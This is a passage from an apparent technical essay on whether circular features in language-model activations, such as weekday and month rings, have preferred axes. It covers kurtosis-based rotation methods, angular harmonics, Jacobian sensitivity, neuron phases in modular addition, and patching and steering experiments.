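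Varimax needs more data when the tails are only slightly heavy. Han and Zhang (2022), in a published *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, studied k symmetric factors with the same kurtosis κ, observed without noise after an unknown rotation. They prove that the rotation can be recovered if the number of samples n is larger than a constant times both

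k log n/(κ − 3)² and k² log² n/(κ − 3)

For a fixed number of factors, the first expression dominates as κ approaches 3. Reducing κ − 3 from 1 to 0.1 then raises the sufficient sample size about a hundredfold, because the height of the kurtosis curve is proportional to κ − 3, while sampling noise falls only as 1/√n. Han and Zhang say it is unclear whether so many samples are necessary.

They also prove that varimax fails when n is larger than k but well below k². With so few samples, a rotation can point about half of the axes at individual data points. Those points then have very large coordinates, whose fourth powers can outweigh the contribution of the true factors. A plane has k = 2, so this overfitting matters mainly for larger blocks.

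Larger blocks also make the search harder. A six-dimensional block has 15 rotation angles, too many to sweep, and the varimax objective has many local optima. Bing, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, point out that Rohe and Zeng's theorem concerns the global optimum, which the usual algorithms may not find. Their method searches for one axis at a time, starting from a trial direction and moving in small steps that increase the average fourth power of the projection. It repeats this search from other starting directions, then replaces the results with the nearest set of perpendicular axes.

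Older one-at-a-time methods force each new axis to be perpendicular to those already found, so errors can build up quickly. Bing and colleagues avoid this by leaving each search unconstrained until the final step. They prove that, under assumptions that include independent factors with kurtosis above 3, a search recovers a true axis if it starts clearly closer to that axis than to the others. The number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with the sample size. The search can stall if it starts equally close to several axes, as on the diagonals of a plane with two heavy-tailed factors.

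A weekday plane doesn't satisfy the assumptions of any of these theorems, because no pair of coordinates in it is independent. Dependence alone wouldn't stop varimax from finding useful axes. The four seasons also have dependent coordinates when the axes pass through the points, and varimax chooses those axes. Varimax fails for weekdays because the fourth powers of the coordinates, summed over the days, are the same for every orientation of the ring.

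### Moments of an n-point cycle

The m-th moment of a projection is the average of its m-th power. For n equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle, every moment below order n is the same in every direction. The proof takes five steps:

1. Take a circle of radius 1 with one point at angle zero. The projection of a point onto the direction θ is cos x, where x is the angle between them.
2. Write cos x as (exp(ix) + exp(−ix))/2. Raising this to the power m gives a sum of terms exp(ikx), where k runs from −m to m in steps of two.
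3. Average each term over the n points. If k is not a multiple of n, the values are evenly spaced around a circle and cancel.
4. If m is less than n, zero is the only multiple of n between −m and m. The surviving term, if there is one, does not depend on θ.
5. If m equals n, the terms with k = n and k = −n also survive. Each has the coefficient 2⁻ⁿ, and together they add 2¹⁻ⁿ cos(nθ).

The cycle therefore has the same moments as a uniform circle up to order n − 1. At order n, they differ only by a ripple of height 2¹⁻ⁿ. Mathematicians call a set of points with matching lower-order moments a spherical design.

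For four seasons, the fourth moment along direction θ is 3/8 + (1/8) cos 4θ, so kurtosis can detect the orientation. For seven weekdays and twelve months, it is 3/8 in every direction. The months first differ from a circle in their twelfth moment, which is 0.2256 + 0.0005 cos 12θ. Measuring the cos 12θ term along a single direction to three standard errors would take about four million samples, even if the points had no scatter.

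The seventh moment of the weekday ring is (1/64) cos 7θ. It changes sign when the direction is reversed, so no even function of the projection can detect it. The fourteenth moment is the first even moment that varies with direction. On an exact ring of weekdays, a search that relies on fourth powers therefore has zero gradient everywhere, and the method of Bing and colleagues would stop at its starting direction. On a real sample, the result would depend on chance fluctuations and on any unevenness in the ring.

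The absolute value is not a polynomial, so it responds to ripples of every even order, though only weakly. In the mean absolute projection, a full ripple of order k has an amplitude of 2/(k² − 1) relative to the mean. The leading ripple has order 14 and an amplitude of 1.0 per cent for weekdays, and order 12 and an amplitude of 1.4 per cent for months. When the smaller ripples are included, the highest and lowest values differ by 2.5 per cent for weekdays and 3.4 per cent for months.

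For weekdays, even this small signal mostly disappears when a criterion adds the values for two perpendicular axes. The curve repeats three and a half times over a right angle, as it does for the entropy of a projection, so a peak on one axis coincides with a trough on the other. This is why the average sum of absolute values in the weekday plane varied by only 0.7 per cent. For months, the curve repeats three times over a right angle, so the variations on the two axes reinforce each other.

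### Measuring the angle directly

Projecting the points onto a line discards most of the information about a ring's orientation. A better method uses the angles themselves. The angular harmonic of order k is

aₖ = average of exp(ikφ)

where φ is a point's angle about the ring's centre. For an n-point cycle, all the harmonics from order 1 to n − 1 are zero, and the harmonic of order n has size 1. If the whole ring turns by an angle α, the angle of aₙ increases by nα. The estimate of the ring's orientation is therefore the angle of aₙ divided by n.

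Dividing the angle of aₙ by n leaves n possible orientations, spaced 360/n degrees apart, because the angle is defined only up to a full turn. The spacing is 51.4 degrees for weekdays and 30 degrees for months. The harmonic also doesn't determine whether the days run clockwise or anticlockwise. These ambiguities are exactly the symmetries of the cycle, so no other statistic of the unlabelled points could resolve them.

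Radio engineers have long used the same method. In phase-shift keying, a transmitter encodes data by choosing one of M evenly spaced angles for each symbol, and the channel rotates all the symbols by the same unknown angle. *Carrier phase and amplitude estimation for phase shift keying* (2013) describes a popular estimator that goes back to Viterbi and Viterbi. It scales each received symbol to length 1 and raises it to the M-th power. This makes all the transmitted angles the same, which removes the data. The estimator then averages the results, possibly giving more weight to strong symbols, and divides the angle of the average by M to estimate the rotation.

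*Analytical Investigations on Carrier Phase Recovery in Dispersion-Unmanaged n-PSK Coherent Optical Communication* (2016) describes a version for optical links that raises the symbols to the n-th power without first scaling them to length 1. The scaled version is safer for activations because, without scaling, a point 1.5 times as far from the centre would count about 17 times as much when raised to the seventh power.

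The estimator's ambiguity on a weekday ring also occurs in radio. *Phase-Equivariant Polar Coded Modulation* (2023) explains that when the set of transmitted symbols has a rotational symmetry, a receiver that isn't given the data in advance can estimate the phase only up to that symmetry. With four symbols spaced a quarter turn apart, it can find the phase within a quarter turn but not which quarter turn is correct. Pilot symbols, whose values are given to the receiver in advance, can resolve the ambiguity, just as someone interpreting a weekday ring can use a point known to be Monday.

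Unequal frequencies affect the order-7 harmonic much less than kurtosis. On an exact weekday ring, exp(7iφ) is the same for every day, so a₇ has size 1 however often each day occurs. In the Monday-heavy sample, the harmonics of orders 1 to 6 all rise to 0.09, but a₇ does not change. This holds only if the analyst measures the angles from the true centre of the ring. The weighted mean is shifted towards Monday, so the analyst should use the average of the seven daily means as the centre.

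An irregular ring changes the estimate, though often only slightly. If Monday alone moves 10 degrees towards Tuesday, a₇ falls to 0.92 and the estimated orientation turns by 1.2 degrees. In the same case, the first principal component points almost at Tuesday.

Extra clusters can have a larger effect. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found a separate group of "weekend" activations between Saturday and Sunday, and groups for the seasons among the months. Suppose a tenth of the points in an otherwise even weekday ring lie exactly midway between Saturday and Sunday. For these points, exp(7iφ) is the negative of its value for the seven days, so a₇ falls to 0.8. The fourth harmonic rises from zero to 0.1, which is enough for varimax to find an axis through Wednesday and the middle of the weekend. This axis would reflect where the model places "weekend", even though the seven days would still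 be evenly spaced.

### How scatter weakens the harmonic

Real activations scatter around each day's position, and scatter weakens high-order harmonics the most. If the angles around each point follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, in radians, the n-th harmonic shrinks by the factor

exp(−n²s²/2)

For the weekday ring, we use the two scatter figures reported for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.23 and 0.65 of the ring's radius. We treat each as a root-mean-square distance in the plane and assume the scatter is equal in every direction. Half of the squared scatter is then along the circle, so s is approximately the figure divided by √2. The estimates that follow are our own calculations, not published measurements.

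With a scatter of 0.23, s is 0.163 radians, or 9.3 degrees, and about 0.52 of the weekday harmonic remains. With a scatter of 0.65, s is 0.46 radians, and only about 0.006 of the harmonic remains according to the formula.

The smallest detectable harmonic depends on the number of independent samples, N. When points are spread uniformly around a circle, the measured harmonic has a typical size of 1/√N and exceeds three times that value by chance in about one case in 8,000. With that threshold, a search over twenty orders would give a false alarm in about one case in 400.

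| Scatter, as a share of the radius | Remaining weekday harmonic | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| 0.23 | 0.52 | 33 |
| 0.65 (rough) | 0.006 | 280,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the scatter is small compared with the radius. With a scatter of 0.65, some points land near the centre or on the far side of it, and their angles no longer follow a Gaussian distribution. An exact calculation for round Gaussian scatter in the plane shows that about 0.018 of the harmonic remains, which would require about 28,000 samples. For a scatter of 0.23, the exact calculation only changes the remaining fraction from 0.523 to 0.518.

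At the threshold, the estimated orientation is typically off by about 2 degrees, apart from the 51.4-degree ambiguity. Months need more data at the same scatter because their harmonic has a higher order. According to the approximate formula, a scatter of 0.23 reduces the month harmonic to 0.15 of its original size, and detecting it would take about 400 samples.

A harmonic above the threshold rules out a uniform circle, but it does not prove that seven clusters are evenly spaced. Seven tight clusters at random angles would typically have an a₇ of about 0.38, far above the threshold in a large sample, but their lower harmonics would usually be about as large. Evenly spaced clusters have lower harmonics near zero when each day has equal weight, so the analyst should examine orders 1 to 6 as well as order 7.

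### Separability and mixture indices

A sweep over angles can also test whether a plane contains one feature or two. Engels and colleagues use it for this purpose. In their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent.
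- The feature is a mixture, meaning that on some inputs b is zero and only a varies, while the remaining inputs follow a distribution that never overlaps with this one.

Their example of a mixture is an encoding of dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition under any rotation and shift. The definition used in independent subspace analysis has no mixture condition.

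Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only when they are independent. A lower index therefore means a more separable feature.

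For a plane, they subtract the mean, divide by the overall size of the cloud, and try 1,000 rotation angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40 by 40 grid and estimate the mutual information between the two coordinates from the counts. Dividing by one overall size does not whiten the data, so for an elongated Gaussian the estimate would still have a minimum at the principal axes.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band, which can have any direction and position. The band's half-width is a fraction ε (here 0.1) of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre line. A high value suggests that many points lie on a line, as they would if a one-dimensional feature were active on its own.

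The separability index is the lowest value on the mutual-information curve, whereas a preference for certain axes depends on how much the curve varies. The two can occur in any combination:

| Points in the plane | Lowest mutual information | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 0 | Flat |
| Uniform square | 0 | Lowest when the axes are parallel to the sides |
| Uniform circle | High | Flat |
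| Seven exact points | 1.95 bits | Drops from 2.81 to 1.95 bits every 12.9 degrees |

The Gaussian and the circle lie at opposite ends of the index, yet neither has preferred axes. For the seven exact points, one coordinate normally identifies the day, so the mutual information is 2.81 bits. When an axis passes through a day, the other six days share coordinates on that axis in pairs, and the mutual information falls to 1.95 bits. Mutual information can therefore distinguish directions on an ideal weekday ring, which kurtosis cannot, although scatter smooths out the drops.

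Engels and colleagues applied both indices to 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions from GPT-2. For each cluster, they averaged the scores over several planes of neighbouring principal components, then ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. They also ranked the clusters on each index separately and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two ranks. By that score, weekdays came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

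The weekday plane has a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical clusters, which is evidence that it holds a single feature. The ranking does not test whether that feature has preferred axes. Testing that would require computing the whole mutual-information curve for the plane and comparing the depth of its dips with the depth found when the same points are placed at random angles.

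## Settling the orientation with labels, downstream weights and interventions

Even if we knew the distribution of unlabelled points exactly, a weekday ring would still have 14 possible orientations, so further evidence has to come from outside the distribution. We can locate Monday on the ring using labels from the text that produced each activation. The weights of later layers and their response to interventions can show whether the model treats some directions in the plane differently from others.

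### Labelled points

If we know the ring's centre and which point is Monday, the only orthogonal transformations that keep Monday in place are the identity and the reflection across the line through Monday and the centre. One labelled point therefore determines the rotation but not the reflection, even on a uniform circle, where the distribution alone cannot rule out any transformation in O(2).

A second labelled point fixes the reflection, provided that it is not in line with the first point and the centre. If the first point is January, the second can be any other month except July, which is opposite January on an ideal ring. No two days of the week are opposite each other, so any second day works. In a block of d dimensions, we need d labelled points whose directions from the centre are linearly independent.

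Labels also reduce the data needed. With a scatter of 0.65 of the ring's radius, detecting the sevenfold harmonic of unlabelled points took about 28,000 samples. If the centre is known and the scatter is equal in every direction, averaging 100 activations for Monday gives its direction with a typical error of about 2.6 degrees. The sentences for different days should have similar contexts, because differences in the preceding words can shift one day's average relative to the others.

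Engels and colleagues use labels to fit a "circular probe", a linear map from the five leading principal components to a unit circle, with (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)) as the target for day α. The first coordinate peaks at the day numbered 0. If we started numbering from another day, the targets would turn by some rotation Q, the best map P would become QP, and the error would stay the same. Labels let us compare coordinates between models, but we still choose which day to put on the first axis.

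### How strongly later layers respond to each direction

Let F be the map from an activation to some later quantity, such as the activation at a deeper layer or the probabilities of the next word. The Jacobian of F, restricted to the plane, is a matrix J with one column for each axis. Each column lists how fast each output changes as the activation moves along that axis. A small step δ in the plane changes the output by about Jδ, so the squared size of the change is about δᵀJᵀJδ.

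If JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity, steps of equal length have equally large effects in every direction. Otherwise, the effect is larger in some directions than in others, and the eigenvectors of JᵀJ include the directions of largest and smallest effect. These directions do not depend on the initial axes. Rotating the axes by Q replaces JᵀJ with QᵀJᵀJQ, which changes the eigenvectors' coordinates but not their directions in activation space.

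The test can find axes on a perfectly even ring. If a later layer reads only a unit-length "weekend" direction w and ignores the perpendicular direction, then JᵀJ = wwᵀ, with eigenvalues 1 and 0. However, JᵀJ, like a covariance matrix, detects only twofold unevenness, so the test can miss directions that the network uses. For example, three equally strong readers at 0, 60 and 120 degrees give JᵀJ = 1.5I, although each reads a single direction.

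The direction the model responds to most can also change from point to point, because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose that at every day on the ideal ring, a step along the ring has twice the effect of a step away from the centre. At Monday, JᵀJ then has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, so the model responds more to one direction. But this direction rotates from one day to the next, and the average of JᵀJ over the seven days is 2.5I, which favours no direction. The plane as a whole has a preferred direction only if one remains after this averaging.

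We must also decide how to measure a change in the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form JᵀgJ, where the matrix g defines distances between outputs. The same step may change the probabilities of weekday names a lot but a deeper activation only a little, so different choices of g can give different preferred directions.

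### Privileged bases and coordinatewise nonlinearities

Some parts of a network, such as ReLU, act on each coordinate separately. ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, so it moves the point (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we rotate the axes so that the first passes through the original point, its coordinates become (1.414, 0), and ReLU leaves it where it is. The axes in which a network applies ReLU therefore affect what it computes, and researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis. *AERO* (2024), a paper on private inference with language models, notes that removing the nonlinearity, which makes the layer purely linear, restores the freedom to rotate.

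A language model applies these functions inside its layers, to the activations of individual neurons. The weekday ring lies in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Layers read this stream through weight matrices, so a rotation of the stream can cancel against a rotation of the weights. If h is the stream, written as a row, and W a matrix that reads it, then

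(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

for every orthogonal Q. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this numerically to about 14 decimal places, and also shows that rotating the stream without adjusting the weights changes the network's output.

Most models rescale the residual stream before reading it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation does not change this root mean square. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same rotation must then apply to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, from the first layer to the last. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor after the division. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts these factors among the privileged objects that can prevent the cancellation.

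This symmetry relates one network to another with different weights, so it does not imply that a trained network, with its weights fixed, responds equally to all directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes how training makes the statistics of some residual stream coordinates differ from those of the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each parameter separately.

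Special coordinates in the stream do not automatically provide axes for a feature plane inside it. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the projections of the unit coordinate vectors onto any given plane have a root-mean-square length of only 0.022. Taken together, these projections favour no direction in the plane, because their outer products with themselves sum to VᵀV, which is the identity when the columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the plane. A few unusual coordinates could still favour a direction, but an experimenter would have to show that they do.

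Neurons offer a more direct connection. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a nonlinearity. Only the part of its weight vector in the weekday plane affects the neuron's response to the ring. If this part has length ρ and angle φ, a point at radius r and angle θ contributes ρr cos(θ − φ) to the neuron's input. The angle φ is the neuron's phase, the position on the ring where this contribution is largest. If the phases of the neurons that read a ring clustered on two perpendicular lines, those lines would be good candidates for its axes.

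### Neuron phases in modular addition

Researchers have studied neuron phases most closely in small networks trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of x + y after division by a fixed number p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned this task and found that they add by rotating around a circle.

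He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23, using all possible pairs. After training, each neuron's weights followed a single wave with 1 to 11 cycles across the 23 numbers. Among neurons with the same number of cycles, the phases were spread almost uniformly, and the averages of the sines and cosines of one, two, three and four times the phase were all close to zero.

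These averages are angular harmonics of orders 1 to 4, this time measured on neurons instead of activations. They would show a single favoured phase, or phases confined to one perpendicular pair of axes, which would give an order-4 harmonic of size 1. A preference for the 23 angles of the input numbers would first appear at order 23, so these averages would miss it. Each number of cycles also has only about 47 neurons, so even random phases would produce harmonics of around 0.15.

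The even spread helps the network to add. When the nonlinearity is squaring, He and colleagues show that a neuron with ω radians per step and phase φ contributes to the score of candidate answer j in proportion to

cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)

apart from a factor that depends only on x − y and ω. The first term is largest at the correct answer. The others are errors that depend on the phase, and they cancel across neurons if the averages of exp(2iφ) and exp(4iφ) are zero.

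| Phases of equally strong neurons | Size of the average of exp(2iφ) | Size of the average of exp(4iφ) |
|---|---|---|
| One phase | 1 | 1 |
| Two perpendicular phases | 0 | 1 |
| Three phases, 60° apart | 0 | 0 |

Two perpendicular phases leave an error term as large as the correct signal at that frequency, and adding neurons with the opposite phases doesn't help. Three evenly spaced phases remove both errors. So this computation works better with three directions than with the two that form a basis of the plane. The calculation assumes a squaring activation, but the network trained with ReLU kept its perfect accuracy when He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring at test time. In their ablations, fully spreading the phases and frequencies also gave the largest gap between right and wrong answers for a given number of neurons.

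*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same uniform coverage for a generalised version of the task. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also found supporting evidence in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, where they trained several kinds of network with p = 59. They allow each neuron one phase for x and another for y. The inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency fill a disc in a plane if the two phases always match, and form a torus in four dimensions if the phases vary independently. In the architecture that produced the torus, the first four principal components each explained about 25 per cent of the variance, as expected if the phases are evenly spread.

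Uniformity is much harder to establish in small groups of neurons. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) plots the phases of a group of 14 neurons, for which random phases would typically give harmonics of 0.27. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a lone ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table need not settle on one frequency, so a neuron may not have a single phase.

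### Patching the weekday and month rings

A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a ring with many similar directions, and Engels and colleagues used this to find rings in language models. They grouped the dictionary directions by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components of these reconstructions, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the feature was active.

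Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" tested whether models use the rings. Seven days with seven intervals give 49 prompts, and twelve months with twelve intervals give 144.

| Model | Correct weekday answers, of 49 | Correct month answers, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the task, so finding a ring in a model doesn't show that the model uses it to calculate. Engels and colleagues therefore intervened on the other two models, at the token that names the starting day or month. They used the circular probe to move the activation to the ideal position of another day or month, and replaced everything outside the probe's plane with its average over all prompts. They repeated this for each of the six other days or eleven other months, and measured how far the model's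 output shifted from the original answer toward the new one.

In early layers, changing only the part of the activation in the plane had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about a different day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five leading principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final token. A plane found by the sparse autoencoder at layer 8 of Mistral also worked, though slightly less well there than a plane fitted with labels. It changed the average logit difference by −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane. (A logit is a word's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.) When both planes were applied at layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted plane had almost no effect.

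These experiments are good evidence that both models use the planes, but they do not test for axes, because every intervention replaces both coordinates at once. A further experiment, at layer 5 of Mistral, came closer to such a test. The researchers placed the activation at 100 angles and at radii from zero to twice that of the ring, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. They concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. Such a map divides the plane into one sector for each answer. The sectors have boundaries and centres, but they do not single out a pair of perpendicular axes.

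### Base-10 addition in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. A model could instead rotate August's point through six steps, as the small networks do.

They located the addition by searching for small subspaces where copying the activation's component from one prompt into another changes the answer as predicted. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could change the starting month and the interval separately in the final token's activation. Just after it, the success rate for changing the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the activation now contained information about the answer. But probes could not reliably find a ring of answers at that token until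 layers 22 to 25. Like the other subspace methods, this search does not fix axes inside the subspaces it finds.

Copying activations between tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. When they copied it from a month question into an addition prompt, Llama gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers.

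The addition mechanism therefore doesn't share the month ring's symmetry. It counts January as 1 and December as 12, which gives the year a starting point that the ring's geometry lacks. It also depends on waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A neuron that reads only the once-a-year plane receives an input with one peak every twelve months. Responses with a period of 2 or 5 must draw on other directions or earlier nonlinear steps, so the mechanism's use of these periods does not select axes in the month plane.

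About 0.2 per cent of the neurons in layer 18, 28 in all, do most of the addition. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the plane for its period. The two parity neurons write in opposite directions along one line, which is enough to separate odd from even. For longer periods, several neurons write in different directions, and their sum points towards the answer. There are only about five neurons per period on average, and random phases would give harmonics of about 0.45 with so few, so a count of phases could not show whether they cluster at particular values.

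Feucht and colleagues still find a ring of months at the token that names the month, where Engels and colleagues intervened. A calculation can take its input from the ring without working by rotation around it. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, on questions that count forwards, and did not study how Llama converts a sum such as 14 back to a month.

### Steering along the ring

If the ring has no preferred positions, moving an activation steadily around it should change the model's output steadily. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with arithmetic prompts similar to those of Engels and colleagues. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then compared moving along this curve with moving in a straight line between two days, using 50 points on each path.

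Along the curve, probability passed through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that were not neighbours. To quantify this, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output distributions and added up how far the outputs along each path strayed from it. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the first curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

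They also ran the comparison in reverse, by searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the ring more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 compared with 0.42. These results support using the curve to guide steering. But a perfectly symmetric ring would produce the same advantage over straight lines, so the comparison is not evidence for or against preferred axes in the plane.

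### Seven minima of sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues dispute that the curve between two days represents anything. They used neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the weekday token's activation in equal steps around a similar curve at layer 2. The model's output and its activations at later layers changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly between them. This difference in speed grew from layer to layer.

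They then measured the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 on a grid covering the ring and its surroundings. They summarised it at each point by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which combines the responses to all directions. The norm had seven minima, one at each day. The areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

The table shows the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for three models. In GPT-2 XL, the later measurement was at layer 42.

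| Direction of the small step | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the effect is large for steps along the ring and modest for other directions. In GPT-2 XL, it is weak and appears only along the ring. These ratios compare positions, whereas the JᵀJ test compares directions at the same position. The grid contains most of the data for that test, because Gupta and colleagues also recorded the responses along the ring and towards the centre at every point. It lacks only the off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ, which depends on how much the two responses overlap. If the pattern had exact sevenfold symmetry, the average of JᵀJ around the ring would be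 a multiple of the identity and would favour no pair of axes.

Weekday names are discrete, and steering around the ring strongly changes their logits even when their probabilities are tiny. Gupta and colleagues therefore excluded all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a preceding space) and recomputed the output. The overall effect became much smaller but the seven peaks remained, so the weekday logits amplify the pattern without fully explaining it. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern. The tokens with the strongest sevenfold pattern were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no closer to those of weekday names than a random token's.

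### Time of day and uncertainty

If positions between Monday and Tuesday have a meaning, some texts should produce activations there. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move Mistral's activation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift in Llama with clock times, but it never exceeded 6.3 degrees, about a seventh of the smallest gap between neighbouring days (44 degrees). Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

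To test whether the model uses these shifts, the researchers moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along a direction that separates early from late times, but does not follow the ring, changed the prediction by 1.8 hours in one direction and 1.1 in the other. Llama represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

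Uncertainty between two days is another candidate. Gupta and colleagues varied sentences from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through an even balance to the opposite, and measured the activation at the final full stop. As the balance became more even, the points moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days rather than round the ring towards the other. At an even split, the average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than in the fully committed sentences, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Other phrasings, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern, although the spokes of neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

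Averaging these points could be misleading, because if half lie near Monday's spoke and half near Wednesday's, the average falls near Tuesday's even though no sentence has put a point there. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by analysing the two groups separately. Points from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between days either. After the researchers subtracted the shift common to all seven days, the clusters kept their orientation across contexts.

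### The dispute over continuity

Part of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation at layer 28, at the position where the model gives its answer. Gupta and colleagues changed the weekday's own token at layer 2. On the same arithmetic prompts, they found steps at the weekday's token and a smooth response at the answer position. Steering the weekday's token gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but the success rate fell to zero by layer 22. Steering the answer position did not work until layer 18, and its success rate reached 83 per cent by layer 31.

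Both results can therefore be correct. Near the output, a mixture of the activations for Monday and Tuesday can become a mixture of their probabilities fairly directly. When the mixture is made in an early layer, later layers can move it towards one day. A smooth response at layer 28 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the space between days in its earlier layers.

Engels and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues also disagree less than it first appears. Engels and colleagues noted that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. They treated the shifts for early and late times as a sign that Mistral can map intermediate values to the ring. The small shifts in Llama and the lack of a causal effect weaken that reading, but Gupta and colleagues ran their causal test only in Llama.

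Gupta and colleagues qualify their conclusion. Earlier work suggests that the activations a model normally produces lie in regions of low sensitivity, but it remains unclear what causes these regions and whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. The high sensitivity between days might be specific to the curve they fitted. Days are also discrete, so the finding may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour. The first two objections apply less to the evidence from uncertainty and web text, because it shows where the points from real sentences lie.

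### Seven landmarks and two axes

The seven spokes are preferred directions in a reasonable sense, since the points gather there and, at least in Llama and Mistral, the later layers respond less to small changes there. But a basis of a plane has two vectors, and the spokes don't determine which two to choose. No two spokes on the ideal ring are perpendicular. The angle nearest to 90 degrees is 102.9 degrees, between days two apart such as Monday and Wednesday.

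If the axes need not be perpendicular, any two of the seven spokes can serve as axes, because no two lie on the same line. That gives 21 possible pairs, and each describes the same day differently. With Monday and Wednesday as axes, Tuesday is 0.80 times Monday plus 0.80 times Wednesday. With Monday and Tuesday as axes, Wednesday is -1 times Monday plus 1.25 times Tuesday. These formulas depend on which days we chose as axes, so they don't show how the model represents a day.

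The spokes are more useful as landmarks. We can describe a point by its nearest day and its distance from the centre, as Gupta and colleagues do for uncertain sentences. The distance is the same whichever orthonormal axes we choose, and the day label gives the direction without assigning a meaning to any other line in the plane.

The measured ring has unequal gaps, unlike the ideal one, so we could rank the 21 pairs, for example by how close each comes to a right angle. But small differences in spacing would determine which pair came first, and none of these experiments tests whether later layers use that pair differently from the other 20.

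## What may and may not be claimed about a circular feature

The seven spokes of a weekday ring don't determine a pair of axes, but many of the claims researchers want to make about the ring don't need axes. Researchers can test whether a claim depends on the axes by rotating them by some angle, rewriting the coefficients and checking whether the claim still holds, then reversing the second axis and checking again.

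| Claim about the ideal weekday ring | After turning the axes | After reversing the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Every day is at distance 1 from the centre | True | True |
| Monday and Tuesday are 51.4° apart | True | True |
| Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday | True | True |
| The week runs anticlockwise | True | False |
| Monday's coefficients are (1, 0) | False | True |
| The second coefficient is the sine of the day's angle from Monday | False | False |

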